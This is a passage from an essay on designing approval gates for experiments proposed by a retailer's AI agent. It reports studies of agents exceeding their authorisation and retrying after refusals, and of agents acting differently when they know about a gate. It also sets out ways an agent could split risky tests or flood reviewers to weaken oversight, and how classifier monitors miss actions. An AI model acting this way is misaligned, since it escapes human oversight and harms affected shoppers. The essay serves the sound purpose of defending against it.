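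*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* derives a similar condition for checking financial documents but does not test it. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives some numerical support from an environmental case study. Sending uncertain cases to a reviewer cost slightly more than full automation (0.275 against 0.268) when a missed problem cost 5 units, but 78% less when a missed problem cost 100 units.

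The condition above assumes reviewers never reject a good experiment. If they reject a fraction f of the good ones, each worth V to the company, the right side becomes c + (1 − p)fV. With f at 5% and V at $1,000, this adds $49 and brings the cost to $249. The review of the checkout page saves $243, so it is no longer worthwhile.

The cost of delay also depends on how busy the reviewers are. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), a longer queue raises the cost of each minute of review because other work has to wait, so the threshold rises and reviewers check less. If congestion raised the grocer's cost from $200 to $400, only experiments with a residual harm above $40,000 would get a full review. That may be efficient when the amount of work is fixed, but an agent controls how many proposals it makes and could submit enough to reduce its own oversight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*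 recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer. The grocer could stop the agent from submitting new proposals when the reviewers reach that load.

### Why consent and legal rights stay out of the sum

The threshold compares amounts of money, but a violation of someone's rights may not cost them money. If a hidden test on a million people causes no measurable loss, H is zero and the threshold never requires a review, no matter how many of them would have refused to take part. The Facebook experiment was close to this case.

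A company could try to fix this by adding the expected fine to H. If a forbidden test carries a 1% chance of a $50,000 fine, the expected fine is $500, and the test looks worthwhile if it is expected to earn more than that. But this treats a prohibition as a fee, and it lets the company's gain outweigh the objection of a person who receives none of it.

The privacy assessments that the GDPR and California require involve some weighing, but a responsible person has to do it, using the criteria in the law and recording the reasons. The gate should only check that the assessment has been done and that its result covers the experiment. Where the law or company policy requires consent, the gate should also check for a record of it before doing any arithmetic.

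### Six proposals

The table applies the rule to six proposals from the grocer's agent.

| Proposal | What settles it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Try 50 training settings on a public dataset | It passes the checks for an isolated test | Run, with a spending cap |
| Change a button from "Buy" to "Order now" | A range of approved wordings, if one exists | Run within limits; otherwise a short review |
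| Raise a ranking weight from 1.0 to 1.1 | The approved range above | Run within limits and set aside $280 |
| Raise the cereal price by 5% for half of shoppers | No earlier step applies | Full review |
| Train a model on shoppers' private messages | Company policy forbids it | Refuse |
| Change credit limits on the grocer's store card | Lending and privacy law | Hold for legal staff, then a full review |

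The training sweep is the simplest case, but a public dataset can still contain personal data or have a licence that forbids commercial use. The gate therefore checks the dataset's label as it would for private records.

A small code change to a button can still do harm. Changing the text to "Order now" is probably harmless, but "Try it free" on a button that starts a paid subscription could deceive thousands of people. An approved range for text should be a list of permitted wordings, since a limit on length or colour wouldn't separate deceptive wording from harmless wording.

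The price rise shows how the threshold can fail when p is set too low. Suppose 10,000 shoppers pay $5.24 instead of $4.99, and automatic refunds later repay 96% of the $2,500. If 25 shoppers also cancel memberships worth $100 each, the residual harm is $2,600. With p at 2%, as for the checkout page, a review with a 50% chance of preventing the harm would save only $26. But this harm doesn't depend on a fault, because half of all shoppers pay more even if the test works as planned. So p should be close to 1, and the review saves about $1,300. The reviewer also has to consider whether shoppers should know about the test. In New York, the proposal may have to go to a lawyer first because of the state's notice requirement.

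The table's entry for the private messages assumes that the grocer has promised not to train on them. If shoppers had specifically agreed to this use, the proposal would go to privacy staff instead.

A change to credit limits can hurt a customer within minutes, for example when a shop declines their card. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for scoring the risk of AI agents, gives its highest impact score, 10 out of 10, to an agent that can write directly to a credit decision system without human confirmation. Confirmation may prevent a bad change but doesn't make one easier to repair. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) states that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorises it. The grocer should therefore use the same method to estimate the unrecoverable share whether or not a manager has signed the proposal.

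### How often do agents exceed their authority?

The gate can make the six decisions well only if it has accurate facts about each proposal, and the agent is a poor source of those facts. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents go beyond what a user has authorised. The researchers collected 44 documented cases of this and turned them into 286 tasks. Each task had an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of actions that the instruction didn't cover. In one task, the user wanted help with a programming error and let the agent consult a forum. The agent found the right fix, but also posted the user's sensitive code in a forum reply.

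The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. The rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the tasks they completed, so a good result didn't show that an agent had stayed within its authority. A check for harm would also have missed violations, since 36.6% of them were in tasks where the unauthorised action caused no direct safety or privacy harm. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so defending against attackers wouldn't solve the problem.

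These figures don't measure the rate in everyday work. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from known failures and deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible. On the other hand, they counted only the actions on each task's list, so they may have missed others. The tasks were also short, limited to five minutes each.

Agents that asked the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't ask. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This is only an association, because agents that ask may already be more cautious or may have noticed the boundary, so requiring every agent to ask might not bring the same improvement. An agent that doesn't recognise the boundary also won't know when to ask, so the gate itself has to stop unauthorised experiments.

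### Enforcing the rule

The gate should label each proposal based on its code and the data it accesses, without relying on the agent's description. It can compare the settings before and after the change, record which data the test reads in a trial run, and look up which users the test would include. If the agent describes a proposal as a speed improvement but the code reads purchase history, the mismatch is a reason to send the proposal to a person.

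The labels have to cover values as well as types of action. Narasimha gives the example of a command that changes how many copies of a program are running. The command is routine, but setting the number to zero shuts the program down. In Narasimha's framework, one piece of software checks the command before it reaches Kubernetes, and Kubernetes checks it again, so a mistake in one set of rules doesn't let a harmful command through.

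*AgentTrust* (2026) also labels actions by what they do. Its rubric raises the risk level if an action is hard to undo, reaches beyond the agent's own project or involves passwords and keys, and sends actions with conflicting signals to review. Rules like these can't settle every question of meaning, such as whether a button's new wording is misleading. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns about actions that affect the controls themselves, including detection thresholds and the software that verifies the agent's work. The grocer should forbid its agent from editing the gate's labels, ranges or budgets.

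Each human approval should cover one exact change. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the design company MewDesign does this for code written by agents. Each approval is a single-use receipt that records who approved which action, on which version of the code and in which environment. In one case, new code arrived after a person had approved a change, and the system rejected both the approval and the earlier test results. Only five changes in the published record reached this stage, of which three went on to a test release and two stopped. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that a change could occur in the brief gap between the check and the action.

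Narasimha's method ties each approval to a hash, a short code calculated from the exact command and its values. Changing a single digit produces a different hash, which makes the approval invalid. In the grocer's case, approval to charge 1% of shoppers $5.24 for a week would not cover charging them $5.34 or charging 50% of shoppers.

An approval can become outdated when circumstances change, even if the proposal stays the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an approved invoice whose supplier the company then blocks, so the old approval no longer permits the payment. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured this effect in five simulated self-adjusting systems, including a sensor network. When they judged the same actions again eight simulation steps later, the verdict had changed in either direction for 5.3% to 48.4% of actions, depending on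 the system.

Shraga and colleagues then gave each approval its own lifetime:

lifetime = distance from the limit ÷ recent change per step

With this rule, at most 1.8% of approvals were no longer valid when used, down from between 3.4% and 24.7%, though part of the improvement may come from blocking more actions. Simulation steps don't translate into days, so the study doesn't supply a standard expiry date, but the grocer can still use the formula. If someone approves a cereal promotion on condition that at least 1,000 boxes stay in stock, and the current 4,000 boxes are falling by 500 a day, the approval should last six days at most. A sudden rush could bring stock below 1,000 sooner, so the gate should check the stock again when the test starts.

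An unanswered request must not count as approval. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) either ends a timed-out request or keeps it on hold. An agent can also write a calm explanation for a dangerous command, so *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) puts the checking software's own warning above the agent's text. It also withdraws all open requests when someone stops the agent, so that a late click can't approve an action from the stopped run.

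### Splitting one risky test into small ones

An agent can avoid needing approval under any rule with limits by keeping each experiment below them. If an approved range allowed price rises of up to 3% per test, and each test started from the latest price, ten 3% rises in a row would take the cereal from $4.99 to about $6.71.

If each update is compared only with the one before it, ten updates that each lose 1% could all pass and together lose nearly 10%. The remedy is to measure every change from the value that a person approved. Lonkar does this for an agent's abilities by comparing each update with a fixed earlier version. If the company replaces that version, it has to test the new one against the old and declare how much loss it will tolerate. The total permitted loss is then the tolerance for the latest update plus the tolerances for all the replacements.

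Lonkar also limits how often a harmful update can pass by chance, using one error allowance for the whole series of updates. If the allowance is 5%, the first update can use about 3 percentage points of it and the tenth about 0.03. The count never restarts, so an agent can't gain a fresh allowance by withdrawing a failed proposal and submitting it again. Later updates therefore need more data. With five measures per update, the hundredth needs about 2.6 times as many observations as the first.

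An agent can also split a test across settings. Suppose one test hides the price per kilogram, another moves the cheaper cereals to page two, and a third raises the price of the cereal at the top. Each might pass alone, but together they steer shoppers towards an expensive box and make it harder to notice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a similar problem, where a group of agents can carry out an action that no single agent has permission for.

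The gate can catch some of these combinations by grouping tests that affect the same page, product or shoppers and applying one limit to the group. The harm budget caps the total harm even when the gate fails to group related tests, but only for harms that someone has estimated. Software will probably miss some combinations that a person would recognise, so someone should regularly read a list of everything the agent has changed on each page.

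### Do the numbers feign precision?

A figure such as $243 is less exact than it looks because it is based on guesses. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* warns that a universal set of risk weights would create "false precision", because the same error has different consequences in different companies. *Recursive Governance* uses impact scores from 1 to 10, and two careful managers could give the same experiment a 6 and an 8. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral*, a risk score with hand-picked weights was worse than the alternatives at choosing cases for review at every review rate shown.

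A biased measurement does more damage than an imprecise one. In simulations by Lonkar, harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10, but the evaluator rated every update 0.25 too high. A gate that relied on the evaluator's ratings accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten updates. A gate that first compared the evaluator with an independent reference accepted no harmful updates, but with the smallest samples it rejected about a third of the good ones.

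The rule limits this problem by using yes-or-no checks before any estimate of harm. For the threshold, the grocer should try a range of plausible values for p. If p could be from 0.5% to 4%, a review of the checkout page saves between $61 and $486 when the harm is $24,320. The $200 cost falls inside that range, so the page should get a full review. When the harm is $2,432, the saving is between $6 and $49, so a short look is enough for any p in the range.

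Without a rough number, people usually rely on an unwritten judgement, which is no more accurate and much harder to check. If the gate assigns a 2% chance of harm to each of 100 experiments, about two should be harmful. If six are, that is strong evidence that 2% is too low, and the grocer could raise the estimate and send more experiments to review.

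## Does human approval catch the experiments it should?

The review threshold in the approval rule assumed that a reviewer catches half of the harmful experiments. The real figure could be much lower, because a gate stops a harmful experiment only if its software sends the experiment to a person, that person recognises the harm, and the person then refuses. The share of harmful experiments that the gate stops is

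s × d × r

where s is the share that reach a reviewer, d is the share of those in which the reviewer recognises the harm, and r is the share of recognised cases that the reviewer can and does refuse. If the grocer's gate manages 80%, 60% and 70%, it stops 34% of harmful experiments. Sorting the proposals perfectly would raise this to only 42%. Reviews also delay good experiments, which is a separate cost.

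None of the four accounts of agent-run systems gives these numbers. AgentX's published rejections, for example, don't separate those made by people from those made by the checking agent. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of approval, where people or committees review an agent's commands, a software release or an academic study.

### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has usually asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. People who get many requests tend to stop reading them closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. It reports that users accept 93% of the requests, and Anthropic's newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

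A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99. To find out how many dangerous commands people miss, someone has to know in advance which ones are dangerous.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Approving it did nothing, since only the text had changed. The same commands also went to "auto mode", in which a classifier (a second model that checks each action) takes the user's place. The published totals give these results:

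| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have caught 89.6%, so human review would have added almost nothing. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' result, since they refused just 17% or so of dangerous commands even early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

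The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it made auto mode the default for many customers a week after publishing the findings. Its data from real use agree with the test results but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But people choose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may be doing riskier work.

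At some point, 62% of users had also turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. This lowers s in the formula. If a company interrupts its engineers too often, they may disable the gate.

The classifier also misses some of the actions it should catch. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the classifier can't replace careful human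 review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The finding about fatigue probably applies to experiments on users too, because an agent that submits a hundred proposals a week could wear out a reviewer. The catch rates don't carry over directly. A programmer can see from the text that a command deletes a database, and decides in seconds. A reviewer of the cereal test would have more time, but might think the proposal harmless unless told that refunds require an application. And a classifier that is good at detecting destructive commands may not be good at predicting whether shoppers would accept secret price differences.

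### What an agent does after a refusal

A refusal also prevents less harm than it seems to if the agent then tries something else. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with automatic gates and no human reviewers. Its agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, where a separate model scored the risk of each command. A gate refused any command above a set score but let the agent continue. A run counted as harmful if the agent broke one of the sandbox's rules.

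They started with records of 7,200 runs without a gate, of which about 34% were harmful. They then considered two gates, one stricter than the other:

| | Milder gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it refused something | 14% | 41% |
| Harmful runs, if each refusal had ended the run | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Harmful runs when agents could try again | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The milder gate reduced harm by only about 57% as much as one would expect if every refusal were final, and the stricter gate by about 73% as much. Zhao and colleagues had decided in advance to approve a gate only if the data showed that at most 25% of runs were harmful and at least 37% of tasks succeeded. If they had treated refusals as final, they would have approved the milder gate, which failed this test in live runs.

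The old records alone were not enough to make either decision, because they contained no refusals and couldn't show how an agent reacts to one. The researchers had saved the state of the sandbox before each high-scoring command, so they restarted the blocked runs from those points. Restarting them predicted harm in 27.9% and 15.8% of runs, close to the live results, and took 15% of the agent calls needed to test both gates live.

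They also found that agents behave differently when they know about a gate. Agents told about it in the prompt abandoned 181 of 400 runs, more than expected from the records of unaware agents. All these results come from one family of models in a sandbox and a simulated airline office, so the percentages don't apply to a shop, but the grocer should still expect its agent to respond to a refusal. If a reviewer rejects the $5.49 cereal price, the agent might propose $5.39 the next day, or propose removing a discount, which has the same effect. The gate should attach earlier refusals to any similar proposal so that a different reviewer sees them before deciding.

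### Approval boards for software releases

Many companies require a change advisory board, a group outside the team that wrote the code, to approve changes to live software. In 2019, DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, found no evidence that formal external review was associated with fewer failed changes (*Streamlining change approval*). Teams that needed such approval delivered more slowly and tended to release larger batches less often.

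Large batches create their own risks. If each of ten changes has a 2% chance of containing a fault, a release that combines them has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and engineers then have to work out which change caused the problem. An A/B test of ten changes at once also can't show which of them helped. A slow approval process could therefore make the grocer's experiments riskier and less informative.

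Earlier surveys had similar results. *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a blog post by Octopus Deploy, which sells release software, quotes an analysis of DORA's data from 2014 to 2017 in which external approval was correlated with slower delivery but not with the failure rate. According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. That comparison overstates the case against boards because DORA's performance measures include speed, which an approval step reduces almost by definition.

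These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since DORA observes that companies often respond to failures by adding approvals. If boards prevented some failures but mostly existed at companies with fragile systems, the survey could show no difference. Forrester's *The New Change Management* likewise found no benefit from sending every change to a board, but it found that effective change management was strongly correlated with more reliable services. This suggests the problem is reviewing every change, more than review itself.

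*Implementing technology change*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The higher rate doesn't show that boards do harm, because major changes are more complex, and the data don't include how many incidents the boards prevented. But a board that never rejects a change can prevent incidents only by asking for improvements or coordinating the timing.

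All this evidence concerns technical failures, which a distant committee can't easily foresee. The cereal price wouldn't count as a failed change, since the software would work as intended. An outsider may be better than the product team at asking whether shoppers would feel cheated. DORA's findings are a good reason for the grocer to have a colleague check the code and settings, but they are little help in judging whether privacy staff or an ethics committee would catch harm to people.

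### Facebook's internal review

Facebook built such a committee after the dispute over its emotional contagion study. In 2014, it announced an enhanced review for research on particular groups of people or on deeply personal matters such as emotions. *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) described how the process worked, as did a law-review article by Jackman and Lauri Kanerva. The Future of Privacy Forum announced that article's publication in *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*.

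Anyone who does research at Facebook must first attend training on the review process. They then propose each project to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead can quickly approve ordinary product tests, such as a new colour for a button. The lead must send research on particular groups of people or deeply personal topics to an extended group of five experts in research, ethics, law and policy, and can also send them other projects. The five experts often ask others for advice. They weigh the benefits to Facebook, its users and society against the risks, and the research begins only if they all agree.

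Requiring everyone to agree makes a refusal much more likely than a majority vote does. Suppose each of the five has a 20% chance of objecting to a harmful study, independently of the others. The chance that at least one objects is 67% (1 − 0.8^5), but the chance that three or more object is only 6%. Requiring everyone to agree also causes more false alarms, since five people who each object to 5% of harmless studies would block 23% of them. Colleagues at one company also share many assumptions, so the real gain is probably smaller than calculated here.

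The weaker point is how experiments are sorted for review. Facebook's triggers depend on the research topic and the people studied, so they would have caught the contagion study but not necessarily the cereal test, which involves ordinary shoppers and breakfast. A single research lead could have approved that test. University ethics boards often make the opposite mistake, spending time on harmless surveys that they could spend on risky studies. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Review* concluded from limited evidence that many boards don't always use the quicker routes the rules allow, and that some never do.

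Outsiders can't tell how well Facebook's process worked. A comment published by the Petrie-Flom Center (2014), a Harvard centre for health law, welcomed the announcement but found the promised review impossible to assess. Jackman explained the steps but didn't say how many proposals the group had changed or refused, so the account can't be used to estimate d or r.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

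Reviewers recognised a problem with a University of Zurich experiment but couldn't refuse it. To test how well a language model could change people's minds, the researchers secretly posted AI-written comments between November 2024 and March 2025 in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

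A second AI searched users' earlier posts for signs of their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics to make the comments more persuasive. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the AI's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. An approval process that accepted this statement as evidence of consent would have allowed the experiment.

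The university's ethics committee reviewed the Reddit experiment in advance. It was one of four studies in an application the researchers made in April 2024, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice covered most of what people later complained about. But it wasn't legally binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling the users or the forum's moderators. An American IRB reviewing research under the Common Rule could have refused approval.

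While the experiment was running, the researchers also checked every comment for harm before posting it, and still posted comments that claimed false identities. They were looking for harmful wording, but much of the harm came from readers believing that a real victim was speaking to them. More review of individual comments wouldn't have helped, because the decision to use invented people applied to the whole experiment. The researchers had also designed the study, so they had already accepted its main risk.

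The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The first argument has some merit, because people who know that a comment comes from an AI may react differently. But the researchers could have asked the moderators without telling users which comments were artificial. The moderators say they gladly help researchers who approach them first, and they contrasted the experiment with research by OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. The moderators would probably have refused the Zurich design, but that is a poor reason for not asking them.

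Experts and officials disagreed about the size of the harm. The university at first called the risks minimal and considered suppressing the results disproportionate. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Samia Hurst, a Swiss bioethicist, argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants provide a service, so researchers must inform them of even low risks. A data protection official told Swissinfo of concerns that profiling the users might have broken privacy law.

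The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The ethics committee now plans a stricter process and intends to consult online communities before such experiments, but its advice still wouldn't be binding. A company can avoid this problem by turning a reviewer's comments into conditions that the gate enforces. If a reviewer of the cereal test writes "tell shoppers about the test", the test shouldn't start until the notice is on the page.

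### Do gates encourage companies to skip the test?

A company that reviews experiments but not launches gives its managers a reason to launch without testing. Facebook's process had this gap in principle because it covered proposed research. A manager who changed a feature for everyone without studying the result would have had no research for the group to review, although the separate privacy review also covered products.

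Skipping the test can do far more damage than running it. A test on half of shoppers would reveal the fault in the grocer's checkout page after $24,320 of harm. A full launch would cause that much harm in about three days, so the test is worth running if the fault would otherwise stay in place longer than that.

Public opinion may push companies in the same direction. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants across nine areas, including health and education. People often approved of introducing either of two untested policies for everyone but disapproved of a randomised experiment to find out which was better. In the grocer's case, shoppers might accept a red allergy warning or a yellow one, yet object to a test that shows each to half of them. Meyer argues in Nautilus' *Our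 Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that avoiding such tests leaves decisions to the intuition of whoever runs the company or hospital.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute Meyer and colleagues' finding that people are averse to experiments. They concluded from their own research that people "don't dislike a corporate experiment more than they dislike its worst condition". They also identified a problem in Meyer and colleagues' statistical analysis. When they corrected it, the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested, out of nine in the original paper.

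Average approval ratings can make an experiment look less popular than the policies it compares, even when nobody minds the random assignment. Suppose 20% of shoppers object only to the red warning and another 20% object only to the yellow one. Each warning has 80% support, but 40% of shoppers object to something in the test. To rule this out, researchers have to ask the same people about both policies and the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues did so in five preregistered studies (*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, 2020) and found that some people still object to an experiment when they approve of both options.

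So some aversion to experiments is probably real, though people could still disagree about how common it is. All these researchers asked people what they thought of described policies. They didn't measure whether companies with approval gates launch more untested changes, so that part of the objection is plausible but unproven.

Aversion to experiments doesn't explain the anger on Reddit either. Few people would accept a policy of using AI to impersonate rape victims in every discussion, so they could object to the study without objecting to randomisation. A reviewer can likewise ask whether each version would be acceptable if everyone got it. Testing an unacceptable version on only half of users doesn't make it acceptable. Even if both versions would be acceptable, the reviewer still has to consider the secrecy and the unequal treatment. The grocer could openly charge everyone $5.49 for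 cereal, but shoppers may reasonably object to paying more than the next customer without knowing it.

### Making approval more accurate

Asking for fewer approvals is the simplest remedy for fatigue. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run a single action but 39% of the plans it presents for a whole piece of work. They may reject many plans because they prefer another approach, so the difference shows that people pay more attention to plans but not that they catch more dangers. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who leaves his coding to auto mode but reviews each item himself when the work affects other teams. The grocer can similarly approve ranges for ranking weights in advance, leaving its reviewers a handful of proposals a week.

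If even fresh reviewers miss most dangers, they need better information as well as fewer requests. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from the classifier so that they can't sway its decisions, and the classifier did worse on the real overeager actions when it saw those explanations and the results of earlier commands. The grocer's approval screen could similarly start with facts extracted by separate software, such as the old and new prices, the number of shoppers and how refunds work. The reviewer would record a first judgement before reading the agent's reasons. This hasn't been tested on people, but a company could easily try it.

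To know whether the approval process works, the company has to measure how often reviewers catch harmful proposals, and Anthropic's study suggests how. The gate can occasionally insert a seeded case, which is a harmful proposal written to check the reviewers, such as a price test with no way to pay refunds or a ranking test that uses pharmacy purchases. Software must prevent the proposal from running even if a reviewer approves it. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 seeded cases, their measured catch rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

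A low catch rate can change which experiments deserve review. With the assumed catch rate of 50%, a $200 review of the checkout page saved $243. If reviewers caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the review would save $66, less than it costs. Dropping the review would not make shoppers any safer, so the grocer should then improve it or reduce the harm the test could do.

Seeded cases have to be realistic and varied, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. The company should count how many harmless proposals its reviewers refuse, because someone who rejects everything would catch every seeded case. Reviewers may resent secret tests, so it is fairer to tell them that seeded cases exist without saying when they will appear. Even then, the cases test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of harm that the case writers thought of.

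Seeded cases also can't show which harmful experiments never reach a reviewer. To find those, the company needs to randomly audit experiments that the gate approved automatically. Princeton University's ethics board adopted a similar check, in which the full board may review a random selection of studies that a single reviewer approved, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Research expedited with new IRB review protocol* (2012).

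If a fraction q of automatic approvals were wrong, an audit of n of them would include at least one mistake with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 5%, auditing ten experiments gives a 40% chance of finding at least one mistake, and auditing 59 gives a 95% chance. The grocer could audit ten of its agent's hundred weekly tests and reach 59 in six weeks. At half an hour per audit, this would take about five hours a week. If the auditors recognised only half of the mistakes, they would need about 119 audits, or twelve weeks, for the same 95% chance. Including a few known mistakes among the audits would show how well the auditors recognise them.

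The grocer could hold the sampled experiments until the audit is finished, because an audit after an experiment starts can only correct the gate's rules for next time. It could also sample more heavily from experiments that reach many people. The agent shouldn't know which experiments the auditors will pick. Zhao and colleagues' agents changed their behaviour when they knew about a gate, so an agent that recognised an audit might be careful only in audited experiments.

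None of these measures removes the incentive to skip testing. To remove it, the gate has to apply the same questions to an untested launch as to an experiment, including who could lose money, what data it uses and whether the company can repair the harm. This needn't double the work, because the gate can automatically approve launching a new button colour, just as it can automatically approve testing one. If a manager decides to raise the cereal price to $5.49 for everyone tomorrow, the proposal should go to the same person who would have reviewed the test. The reviewer can't object that some shoppers would secretly pay more than others, but can ask why the grocer isn't trying the price in a disclosed test first.
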